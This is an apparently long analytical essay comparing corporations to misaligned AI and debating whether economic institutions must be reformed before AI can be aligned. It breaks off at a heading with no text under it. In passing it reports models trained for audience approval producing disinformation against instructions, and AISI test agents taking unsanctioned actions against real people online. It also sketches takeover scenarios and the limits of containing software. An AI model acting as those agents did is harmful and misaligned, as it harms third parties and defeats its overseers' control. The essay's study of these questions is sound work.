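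Kuipers argues that a corporation is more than a name for whatever its managers decide. His example is Apple, which fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 and could not have done so if the company and its most powerful member had been the same agent. The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but it is less clear that Apple was anything more than the other senior people who wanted him out. Kuipers grants that the firing was also office politics, but he compares the politics to the activity of neurons, whose competing signals produce a decision that no single neuron makes.

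Corporations also have no fixed lifespan, so their wealth can compound for longer than any person's. Competition eliminates those that fail to protect their wealth, and Kuipers thought this gives the rest a drive to survive. He feared that corporations would subjugate people as people have subjugated chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction. By contrast, he considered the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots "very small".

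Two science fiction writers compared corporations to misaligned AI in December 2017. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI tasked with picking strawberries that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that machines without this kind of insight are already around us, and "we just call them corporations". He argues that the people in charge are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

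Later that month Stross (2017) described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" in a keynote speech at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. A brewery and an insurer have different purposes, but both end up pursuing revenue because they would go bust without it. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of systems with very different final goals to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as getting money, because they help with almost any goal.

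Kuipers meant his account to cover governments, unions and churches as well as companies, but most later writers discuss only companies. Readers of *The UFAI among us*, a post on the same theme ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), asked why governments and religions should not count too. One accused such writers of singling out organisations they already disliked. The objection matters for efforts to control corporations, because the controller would usually be a government, which Kuipers also considers an artificial agent with its own goals.

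### Three conclusions from one comparison

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, observes that people who accept the comparison disagree about what it implies, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that corporations are a clear threat and need much tighter control. Others argue that corporations have helped to make people far richer, with fairly minor side effects, so there is little reason to worry about AI. A third group thinks that society has kept corporations useful without letting them kill everyone, and that we might learn from the same methods how to control AI.

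Chiang thinks the real danger is the power of corporations such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. He suggests that technologists imagine a ruthless AI because they run ruthless companies and cannot conceive of moderation as a virtue. In his blog post *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, Romain Brette calls companies "profit robots" and cites oil companies preparing to drill in the Arctic as the ice melts. But he concedes that it "might be a bit dramatic" to call these robots an existential risk. This concession is awkward for anyone who thinks corporations could do more harm than AI, because the people who worry about AI are worried about extinction.

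### Whether a likeness can refute a risk

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that corporations resemble a misaligned superintelligence. Facebook's staff know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this, and a future superintelligence might be in a similar position. But he rejects the resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, he argues, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

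Alexander also objects to using people's psychology to explain away their fears. A patient who says that her husband hates their children may be projecting her own feelings onto him, or he may really hate them. Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, but Hollywood's own scandals have no bearing on how carbon dioxide affects the climate. He adds that Chiang has the history wrong, because the theory of AI risk came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and scientists such as Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

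Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. They said Chiang was using the billionaires' fear of AI to describe capitalism. One of them noted that the comparison would count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes it is harmful. Chiang's later remarks support this reading. The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* quotes him as saying in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism".

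The readers seem right about Chiang's main subject. But he also wrote that the fears, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and that nobody needs to worry about Google's AI research division. The comparison with corporations cannot support either statement, so Alexander's reply succeeds against them. Chiang needed a separate reason to think AI would not become dangerous, and he later offered one. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, reports that Chiang found the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design better and better versions of themselves, less plausible the more he scrutinised its assumptions.

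### An argument that condemns too much

The view that AI will be no worse than corporations has a more careful relative. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes the standard argument for existential risk from AI and rewrites it to be about corporations. In outline, the new version goes like this:

1. Any given corporation is likely to pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to specify human values and any departure from them is likely to bring intense conflict.
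3. Corporations are far more capable than individuals, so they will destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control of the future, and the future will be very bad.

Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. Corporations seek power and their goals differ from the public's, but people generally regard the resulting problems as manageable. Grace asks why we should trust the argument for AI if it fails for corporations.

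People who worry about AI can reply that corporations consist of human beings, who restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace anticipates this and answers that the argument for AI risk then has to mention these limits, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. This seems fair, but it shows only that the argument lacks a premise, and that premise may be true. Grace herself considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. It is still unclear which limits restrain corporations and whether a future AI would share them.

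### How corporations differ from a superintelligence

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, compares the two property by property, and Miles does much the same.

#### Work that many people can share

Corporations are much better than individuals at tasks that people can divide among themselves. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's best. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a large crowd who cooperated over the internet.

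AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews several experiments on small groups, and their results are consistent with this. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals, perhaps partly because members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

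Miles built a simple model to see how much a company could gain from having many people think about one problem. Each member of a team proposes an idea, and the team keeps the best one. The quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. For a team of *n* people,

> average score of the best idea = 100 + 20 × *m*(*n*)

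where *m*(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Team size | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | 228 |

Miles ran a simulation and got lower scores, about 107 for two people and 135 for 1,000, which imply a standard deviation smaller than 20. Either way, each extra person adds less as the team grows. With a standard deviation of 20, the first 99 extra people add 50 points, and the next 900 add only 15. One person would have an idea worth 165 about once in 1,700 attempts. The large team therefore produces good ideas more reliably, but they are still ideas that one person could have had.

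Real teams would do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers can misjudge which idea is best. If half the variance in quality is common to the whole team, the best of 1,000 ideas scores about 146 on average. If ideas are independent but the managers' errors of judgement are as large as the spread in quality, the idea they choose also averages about 146. With both problems at once, the average falls to 126, below the score of ten people in the original model.

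Miles thinks the judgement of the people at the top limits how clever a corporation can be. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it more or less won the game. A company full of Go experts would almost certainly have rejected the move even if somebody had suggested it.

Corporations also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A comment under the AI Impacts article points out that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, because investors had long known that he was wrong for the job. By contrast, a casual chess player who thinks she has found a better move than a modern chess program is almost certainly wrong. A superintelligence in the full sense would have the chess program's advantage over everyone, in business and politics as well as in chess.

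#### Speed

Corporations get through a lot of work but react slowly, and Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control them. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time a single piece of work takes. A disk sent by post has high throughput because it holds a lot of data, but it may take days to arrive. Adding people doesn't speed up every task. Ten people can add up a list of 1,000 numbers faster than one, because each can take 100 of them, but they can't divide up a simulation this way, because each second of it depends on the one before.

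But governments are sometimes slower still. Stross points out that the European Union's directive on cookie notices appeared in 2011, when websites already had many other ways to track their visitors. The European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until eight years after the company's founding, when it had already spread across the world. If governments struggle to keep up with organisations that work at human speed, they would presumably struggle much more with software that works faster.

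#### Self-improvement

An AI might be able to improve the algorithms it thinks with, then use that improvement to find the next one. A corporation can reorganise its departments, but it cannot redesign its employees' brains. Arbital's article adds that very few companies have adopted even modest aids to judgement such as internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how a project will turn out. Perhaps this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

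When a reader raised a similar point about *The UFAI among us*, a commenter replied that corporations do improve themselves, only more slowly. The commenter argued that a company that was limited to 1950s technology but knew today's methods would quickly outmanoeuvre its competitors from that time. That is plausible, but when improvement takes decades, rivals and regulators have time to learn the same methods. Whether AI would improve much faster is disputed. Grace observes that feedback loops can run at very different rates and technology has long helped to improve technology without any explosion.

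#### Staff with interests of their own

A company's employees do not always work towards the same goal, and they care about things other than its profit. An executive may turn down a lucrative scheme for fear of prosecution. If he had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the benefit would go to the company, while he would risk prison. Arbital's article concedes that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world. But even their employees would balk at a plan to turn everybody, including themselves, into paperclips.

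This restraint is strongest when a disaster would also harm the staff. It did little to protect smokers, and it does little to protect a factory's neighbours if the managers live in another town. Employees do sometimes object on behalf of outsiders, as Frances Haugen did when she copied Facebook's internal documents, but a company can go on harming people for years before anyone does.

#### Rivals of equal strength

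A corporation has to deal with other corporations, governments, trading partners and the public. These are all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff, and they can unite against a company that grabs too much.

An AI might not face such opposition. Arbital's article describes a project that is two months ahead of its nearest competitor when its system becomes able to improve itself. If that system thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could do more than 160 years of human thinking in those two months, which might put it too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Grace is less sure that intelligence would win such a contest. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems might own nothing and be widely distrusted. If several developers reached the same point at the same time, each system would also face equally capable rivals.

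These differences supply the premise that Grace found missing. An argument about systems that are fast and single-minded, need no human staff and have no equals does not apply to corporations. But it requires evidence that future AI will have these properties, and a system with only some of them may be no harder to restrain than a large company. The claim that AI will be no worse than corporations is justified only for AI that shares their limits.

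Arbital's article is harsher about the claim that corporations are the real danger, calling it derailing unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. This criticism is fair when someone brings up corporations to dismiss a discussion of AI, but not when they want to discuss corporations for their own sake, as Chiang's defenders say he did.

### What the control of corporations can teach

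An interviewer once asked Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, about a trading program that buys up food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, that most companies are neither good nor evil but simply maximise profits, and he pointed to the rules and laws society has for dealing with them. The car industry is a good example of such rules at work. As Stross recalls, cars in the 1950s lacked standard seat belts, and those of the 1970s had no crumple zones. Regulation made cars much safer, though road accidents still kill about one and a quarter million people a year.

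Russell told the NZ Herald that the fossil fuel industry can be thought of as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising its profit, and that it "has outwitted the rest of the human race". Stross also describes how companies capture their regulators. To regulate a complicated technology, governments need people who understand it, but most of those people have worked in the industry and may go easy on their former colleagues.

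Some of the methods that work on corporations would probably not work on AI. The law restrains companies largely by threatening to punish the people inside them, and a program may have no equivalent of a fear of prison. As the AI Impacts article notes, fences are less reliable for containing software than for containing people. Rules that require a safeguard in advance look more promising, but an AI might be more capable than the person who has to check that the safeguard works.

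AI Impacts asks whether any method of control keeps working as the controlled group becomes more intelligent. A reply under its article suggests looking for cases where people tried to constrain an institution in advance, knowing it would come to outperform them. Constitutions may be the best examples, because their drafters try to bind future governments that will be far more powerful than the drafters ever were. Another comment observes that constitutions often fail, so historians could at least compare the failures with the successes.

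### Corporations that use AI

Miles assumed that corporations do not use AI, because otherwise the problem becomes recursive. This was already not quite true. Stross remarked in 2017 that companies were automating their internal processes increasingly fast, and Kuipers had imagined a financial company with no human workers or even shareholders. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work at some firms. The limits that Miles and Arbital describe are mostly those of human staff, so they apply less and less to these companies.

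In Miles's model, a company can only hire more people whose ideas average 100, whereas software could raise the average. Suppose a system's ideas average 165, with the same spread as people's. Its typical idea would match the best from 1,000 people, and the best of 100 independent attempts would average 215. Copies of the same system may produce similar ideas, which would lower that second figure. The company would benefit only if its managers recognised the better ideas or let the software choose.

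A company cannot react faster than the managers who must approve each step, so if its rivals have stopped asking for approval, it has a strong reason to stop too. Competitors can often buy the same software, so no company need get far ahead of the others, but a regulator that still does everything by hand would fall behind all of them. Replacing employees with AI agents would also remove potential whistleblowers, because an agent that reliably does what the company intends will not take documents to a newspaper.

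Reliable obedience would therefore not remove Chiang's original worry. Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes a later passage in which he imagines an AI that is entirely obedient to people and repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions. He writes that it could easily do as much harm as the consulting firm McKinsey has done, by helping companies make people's lives worse. This AI would be perfectly aligned in the narrow sense. If the agents are not reliably obedient, the company may do things that neither its owners nor the public want. A government would then need to change the company's incentives and ensure that the company can stop its own software.

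## The claim that institutions must be aligned before AI can be

Many people want companies to serve the public better and AI to be safe, and they can usually work towards both at once. The prerequisite claim is that the first aim must be achieved before the second. O'Neill and colleagues write that aligning AI with human values means "first" aligning the economic system with those values. If they are right, engineers who try to make AI safe within today's economy are working on the wrong problem, or at least working on the right one too early.

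### The case for changing the economy first

O'Neill and colleagues draw on post-growth economics, a family of views that rejects growth in gross domestic product as a goal for rich countries. They think an economy organised around endless growth would in effect train its AI to pursue growth too. A superintelligent system with that goal might treat people as little more than resources for its own expansion. They also blame the arms race between companies such as Google and OpenAI, which rewards speed over safety.

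They also worry about the rebound effect, in which a more efficient process ends up using more resources. For example, AI might help a factory halve the energy it uses per item. If lower prices then triple its sales, the factory uses 50 per cent more energy than before, even though the technology worked as promised.

The main remedy O'Neill and colleagues propose is satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising one thing. An AI that plans a city's economy to maximise output would allow dirty water if that raised output enough. If it had to satisfice, its plan would need to provide enough food and clean water and keep emissions below a limit, and no gain in output could make up for missing one of these. The researchers take their list of needs and limits from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram showing that the economy should use enough resources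 to meet everyone's needs without damaging the planet.

They also propose caps on resources, such as data centres' energy use. If the factory's energy use could not rise above its old level, its sales could double but not triple. On ownership, they want countries to govern AI as a global commons, a resource that many communities manage together. The leading AI developers could become non-profits, or governments could take over AI development or run it jointly in a laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

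Several of these remedies do not require a new economic system. A legislature could cap the energy use of data centres in a country that still pursues growth, and engineers at a profit-maximising company could build a system that satisfices, meaning that it accepts a good enough result instead of seeking the best one. O'Neill and colleagues also favour "scientist AI", a software design proposed by Yoshua Bengio and other computer scientists, in which systems explain the world but do not act on it. The remedies therefore support reforming institutions alongside engineering work more than they support reforming institutions first.

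Satisficing would not settle the technical problem either. The Doughnut covers much more than GDP does, but it still leaves things out, and a system could sacrifice those as the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrificed whatever its target omitted. A system that must keep every need met might also resist being switched off, in case a need went unmet afterwards.

O'Reilly reaches a similar conclusion by looking at corporate governance. He argues that because corporations create and own AI systems, the systems "will inherit their objectives". Directors and executives are supposed to restrain a company, but they receive part of their pay in stock options, so they profit from the behavior they should restrain. His example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its painkiller OxyContin.

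O'Reilly also wants developers to train AI on several goals that may conflict. He compares money in business to petrol on a road trip, which the driver must not run out of but which isn't the purpose of the trip. He sees "little hope" of AI that embraces human flourishing unless corporate objectives change. But he also lists steps governments could take immediately, such as registering powerful models and requiring audits.

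The claim that institutions must be aligned before AI can be may rest on any of three arguments. The causal reading concerns how misaligned institutions build AI, the inductive reading takes their failures as evidence about people's abilities, and the outcomes reading concerns how institutions would use an AI that obeyed them.

### Misaligned owners, misaligned systems

O'Reilly's remark about inheritance is an example of the causal reading:

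1. An AI system takes on the objectives of the institution that builds it.
2. The institutions that build the most capable systems have objectives that conflict with the public good.
3. Therefore, their systems will have objectives that conflict with the public good unless the institutions change.

The first premise is too strong. A company that cares only about profit can make money by selling software whose only target is to find tumours in X-rays. O'Neill and colleagues themselves praise AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins. Google DeepMind, which developed it, belongs to one of the largest profit-seeking companies in the world. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and a general system that acts by itself may be different, but the example shows that an unreformed economy can produce useful and obedient AI.

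A more plausible version of the premise is that commercial pressure affects how developers train and test their systems. They may choose targets that are easy to measure, or release a product before they understand it. El and Zou (2025) tested part of this idea in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

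A third model checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. Such content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the writers had instructions to be truthful. In the most extreme case, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while the trained model won 57.5 per cent of its contests against the original. Most of the other changes were much smaller. Llama's false claims about products rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, and its disinformation on social media fell.

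These results support the causal reading because the models disobeyed an explicit instruction. So training for sales can make a system less aligned in the narrow sense, as well as worse for society. But the models were small and trained on an artificial audience, although human readers also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 choices. A company that cared about accuracy could also check the pitches before using them for training.

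The experiment also gives little reason to blame profit in particular. The models that competed for votes produced more disinformation too, and a charity that trained a model to win donations might get the same result. If competition for approval is the cause, making AI companies non-profits would not remove it.

### Failure with companies as evidence

The inductive reading does not depend on who builds AI. *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* asks what hope people have of instilling their values in alien minds if they cannot instil them in corporations, which are simple by comparison and run by human beings. In outline:

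1. People have tried to align corporations with the public good and have failed.
2. Aligning a powerful AI is a similar task, and a harder one.
3. Therefore, people will probably fail to align a powerful AI.

Corporations have a better record than the first premise implies. The post itself cites successes such as the engineering company ABB, which makes money by installing chargers for electric cars. It also describes how speed limits, fines and driving licences give drivers a reason to behave safely. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that societies have governed self-interested agents for millennia by building institutions that are imperfect but correctable. By that standard, many companies are aligned well enough. But people need time and power to correct an institution, and they might not have either if they had to correct a superintelligence.

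The second premise is also open to doubt. An employer cannot change a worker's dislike of hard work, so he offers a bonus instead. Korinek and Balwit point out that AI developers, by contrast, create an agent from scratch. LaCroix similarly observes that an employee brings her own values to the job, whereas an AI system has only the objectives that people program into it. This might make AI easier to align, but LaCroix also thinks nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. An employer who could observe everything a worker did could in theory write a contract that made their different goals harmless, but an error in an AI's objective can cause a failure by itself.

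Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that institutions must be aligned first. If people are bad at aligning anything, a plan that begins by aligning corporations is also less likely to work. The argument needs a further premise, that aligning companies would teach people how to align AI. The post does call corporate reform a "proving ground" for AI. Experience auditing companies might well carry over to AI, but experience designing bonuses probably would not.

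### Obedient AI in bad hands

The outcomes reading assumes that engineers succeed:

1. An AI system that does what its operator intends will help the operator achieve its purposes, whatever they are.
2. Many of the institutions that will operate powerful AI have purposes that conflict with the public good.
3. Therefore, reliable obedience would not be enough to make AI turn out well.

*Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of trading programs that follow the letter of financial regulations but violate their spirit. The programs already do what their owners want, so better technical alignment would not help.

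Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes the idea much further in a thought experiment. Engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, governments hardly interfere with markets, and technology has almost no limits. Firms grow by reinvesting the earnings they keep, so competition favours those that keep the most. In simplified form,

> retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − depreciation − taxes

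Output is what firms produce, and depreciation is the wear on their equipment. Wages, payments to investors and taxes benefit people, but to a firm trying to grow, they are only costs.

Suppose two firms each have $500 million of equipment and produce $100 million of output a year. Each spends $50 million on wages, $10 million on depreciation and $15 million on taxes, which leaves $25 million. One pays $15 million of this to its owners and reinvests $10 million, so it grows by 2 per cent a year. The other has no owners to pay, so it reinvests all $25 million and grows by 5 per cent a year. If these rates continue for 50 years, the firm without owners ends up more than four times as large as the other.

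Pueyo concludes that even the rich could lose out. Firms that paid nothing to human investors would outcompete the rest, and software would replace senior managers. Competition would select the firms that behaved this way, even if nobody gave an AI a hostile goal. However, this depends on governments doing little. A state that kept taxing firms and setting minimum wages could prevent much of it, since no firm would gain an advantage by paying less than the law required.

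This is the most plausible of the three arguments, because an AI that serves a harmful purpose well is not a good outcome. But it shows only that decent institutions are necessary, and they need not come first. A car needs working brakes and a sober driver before it goes on the road, but a mechanic can fix the brakes before the driver is sober.

### Two questions about any AI system

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if we ask separately whether an AI does what its operator intends and whether the operator's interests match the public's.

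| | Operator's interests match the public's | Operator's interests conflict with the public's |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does what its operator intends** | A health agency's system finds contaminated wells, as the agency asked. | A trading program exploits gaps in the market rules, as its owner wished. |
| **AI does not do what its operator intends** | A public institute's test agents attack outsiders. | A casino's chatbot, meant to keep customers gambling, also leaks their bank details. |

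The public institute in the table is a real one, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities and has no profit motive. In July 2026 it ran a test in which AI agents had to solve a cyber security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

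This was far from a permanent loss of control, but it shows that good intentions do not make an AI obedient. A defender of the causal reading could reply that AISI did not build the models, and that the companies that did were racing one another. That may be part of the explanation. But a public-spirited developer would still have to work out what she wants, convey it to the system and get the system to carry it out. Korinek and Balwit describe how each step can go wrong, and none of these difficulties depends on selfishness.

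A public-spirited developer may have a harder task than a selfish one, because well-being is much harder to measure than revenue. Reforming an institution could therefore give it a better goal that is harder to program into an AI.

When the operator's interests conflict with the public's, better engineering can do harm. If a dictator's surveillance system often fails to recognise dissidents, an engineer who fixes it makes matters worse. People who work only on technical alignment therefore have a reason to care who will use their results.

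Even an obedient AI with a well-meaning operator may not be enough. *alignment is not all you need* points out that if advanced AI does all the jobs, it is unclear how people would keep any economic power, even if its developer chooses not to dominate everyone else. Korinek and Balwit add that an altruist who runs a powerful AI on society's behalf becomes a dictator if she misjudges what society wants or society changes its mind. So her good intentions can't replace a democratic process that can correct her.

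### How much each kind of reform could achieve

A made-up example helps show what is at stake in choosing where to start. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of technical failure, in which the AI does not do what its operator intends, and a 30 per cent chance of institutional failure, in which the operator's interests conflict with the public's. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent.

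Fixing the institutions alone would raise this to 80 per cent, because only the technical risk would remain, while fixing the technical fault alone would raise it to 70 per cent. Institutional reform helps more in this example only because we assumed that institutions were more likely to fail, and engineering would help more if we swapped the two numbers.

On the causal reading, the risks are not independent, because careless institutions also make technical mistakes. Suppose the chance of technical failure is still 20 per cent when institutions are sound but rises to 50 per cent when they are not. The overall chance of technical failure is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 29 per cent.

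| | Chance that both go well | Chance of technical failure, if risks are independent | Chance of technical failure, if careless institutions raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 56% | 20% | 29% |
| Cure institutions only | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Cure the technical fault only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The chance that both go well is the same whether or not carelessness raises the technical risk, because carelessness adds technical failures only where the institutions have failed, and those cases already counted as bad. But an AI that nobody can stop might be far worse than an obedient one that makes a company too rich. If so, we should look at the chance of technical failure by itself. Fixing the institutions would reduce that chance by about a third if carelessness raises it, but wouldn't change it if the risks are independent.

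We can also take the causal reading to its extreme and assume that bad institutions always produce technical failure. The overall chance of technical failure is then 44 per cent. Fixing the institutions would cut it to 20 per cent, and only engineers could reduce it further. Institutional reform would be enough to align AI only if the technical problem were trivial for well-intentioned people, and none of these writers shows that it is.

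### Whether reform could arrive in time

These calculations assume that we could simply choose a cure, but people have argued about the profit motive for roughly 150 years, through revolutions and a nuclear-armed Cold War, without agreeing on a replacement. *Full-Stack Alignment* notes that regulation and democratic feedback work over years or decades. The American states' case against Meta took almost three years to settle, and it concerned only young people's use of one company's apps.

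O'Neill and colleagues want far larger changes, including a job guarantee, a cap on incomes and public ownership of AI. Yet they cite a forecast that the first general AI system will arrive in 2032. If that forecast is right, their reforms would have to succeed across much of the world within about six years to be in place before then.

*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) starts from the premise that people are not aligned with one another at any level above the individual, which would make it very hard to align AI with people in general. The same disagreement would delay institutional reform, because people who want institutions to serve society disagree about what would serve it. Requiring fully aligned institutions before anyone works on AI alignment could therefore postpone that work forever.

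Suppose the reform that would raise our chances of success from 56 to 80 per cent has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving in time. Pursuing it would then raise our chances by 2.4 percentage points on average. Technical work that halved the 20 per cent risk of technical failure would raise them by 7 points, to 63 per cent. To match that, reform would need about a 29 per cent chance of arriving in time. Someone more optimistic about politics than about engineering could reasonably choose different numbers and reach the opposite conclusion.

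Pueyo offers one reason for optimism. If unrestrained competition between superintelligent firms would ruin the rich along with everyone else, the people best able to block reform have a selfish reason to support it. But they would have to believe the warning, and the thought experiment depends on extreme assumptions.

The order could also be reversed. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that very capable AI might make it possible to plan an economy around people's needs, which has long been too complicated to compute. If so, part of the economy they want would depend on first having AI that people could trust. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that bad institutions survive partly because of the values people hold. For example, if everyone believes the system is rigged, nobody starts a business that depends on trusting strangers. AI that follows people's existing preferences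 would reinforce such beliefs, while AI with better values could weaken them and so unsettle the institutions. The paper concedes that the people who benefit from those institutions would still have ways to coerce others that no AI can block.

The prerequisite claim is much easier to defend if it says only that the few companies building the most capable systems need different incentives before they build something they can't control. California's law already identifies such developers by the computing power they use. O'Reilly's proposals for registration, regular audits and mandatory disclosure would apply to them without settling the future of capitalism. A cap on computing power could also slow these developers and give engineers more time.

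In our example, suppose these rules cannot change what companies want but do make careless companies more careful, cutting their chance of technical failure from 50 to 25 per cent. The overall chance of technical failure then falls from 29 to 21.5 per cent, almost as low as the 20 per cent that fixing every institution would achieve. But the chance that both go well remains at 56 per cent, because a company with harmful purposes would still have them. The narrower claim therefore answers most of the causal reading but little of the outcomes reading.

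The claim also assumes that the same few companies will keep building the most capable systems. If they slowed down or lost their reason to invest, an army might build similar systems a few years later, with no profit motive and less outside scrutiny. Governments would then have to write rules that also cover themselves.

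## Whether present harms should come first

The present-first objection holds that society should help the people whom technology already harms before it worries about machines that do not exist. A person can hold this view and still reject the prerequisite claim, believing that engineers could align AI even in a badly run economy. The objection reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

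### What the critics asked for

The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from what companies were already doing, which included exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands.

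They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

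*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from the same year, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also says this talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the journal that industry leaders were using such letters to decide who counts as an expert.

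Other critics are milder. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need governing.

Critics who think present harms should come first give three independent reasons. The moral reason is that technology is harming identifiable people now. The evidential reason is that we know present harms exist, whereas future ones are guesses. The distraction argument is that talk of catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present victims.

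### People who are suffering now

Most people feel a stronger duty to those in front of them than to the victims of a future catastrophe. An artist whose drawings a company has taken can say who wronged her and what she wants done about it, which future victims can't yet do. Similarly, a government will spend far more to rescue ten trapped miners than on ventilation that would save ten miners' lives over the next decade.

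Helping present victims first, as we do with trapped miners, is hard to justify on the grounds that we know who they are. Anyone an AI system kills in 2040 would also have a name, and is probably alive today. The moral reason to put present harms first is stronger when someone is committing a wrong. A company that exploits its workers has to stop, and it can't excuse itself by paying for research on AI catastrophe, just as a factory can't excuse poisoning a river by paying for research on earthquakes. Present victims therefore have a claim against the company, and against the courts and regulators who should enforce it. It is less clear that they have the same claim on a donor or a young researcher who has wronged nobody.

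Gebru and her colleagues blame the neglect of present victims on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a very important moral priority, or even the most important. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who criticises the view, introduces it with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be far worse because nobody would survive to rebuild, and all the lives and achievements that might have followed would be lost.

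People can worry about extinction without caring about distant generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who cares only about present people has reason to take that risk seriously if she believes the 1 per cent estimate. So giving priority to present people does not by itself settle whether present harms should come first, and much depends on whether such estimates are believable.

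### What we know and what we guess

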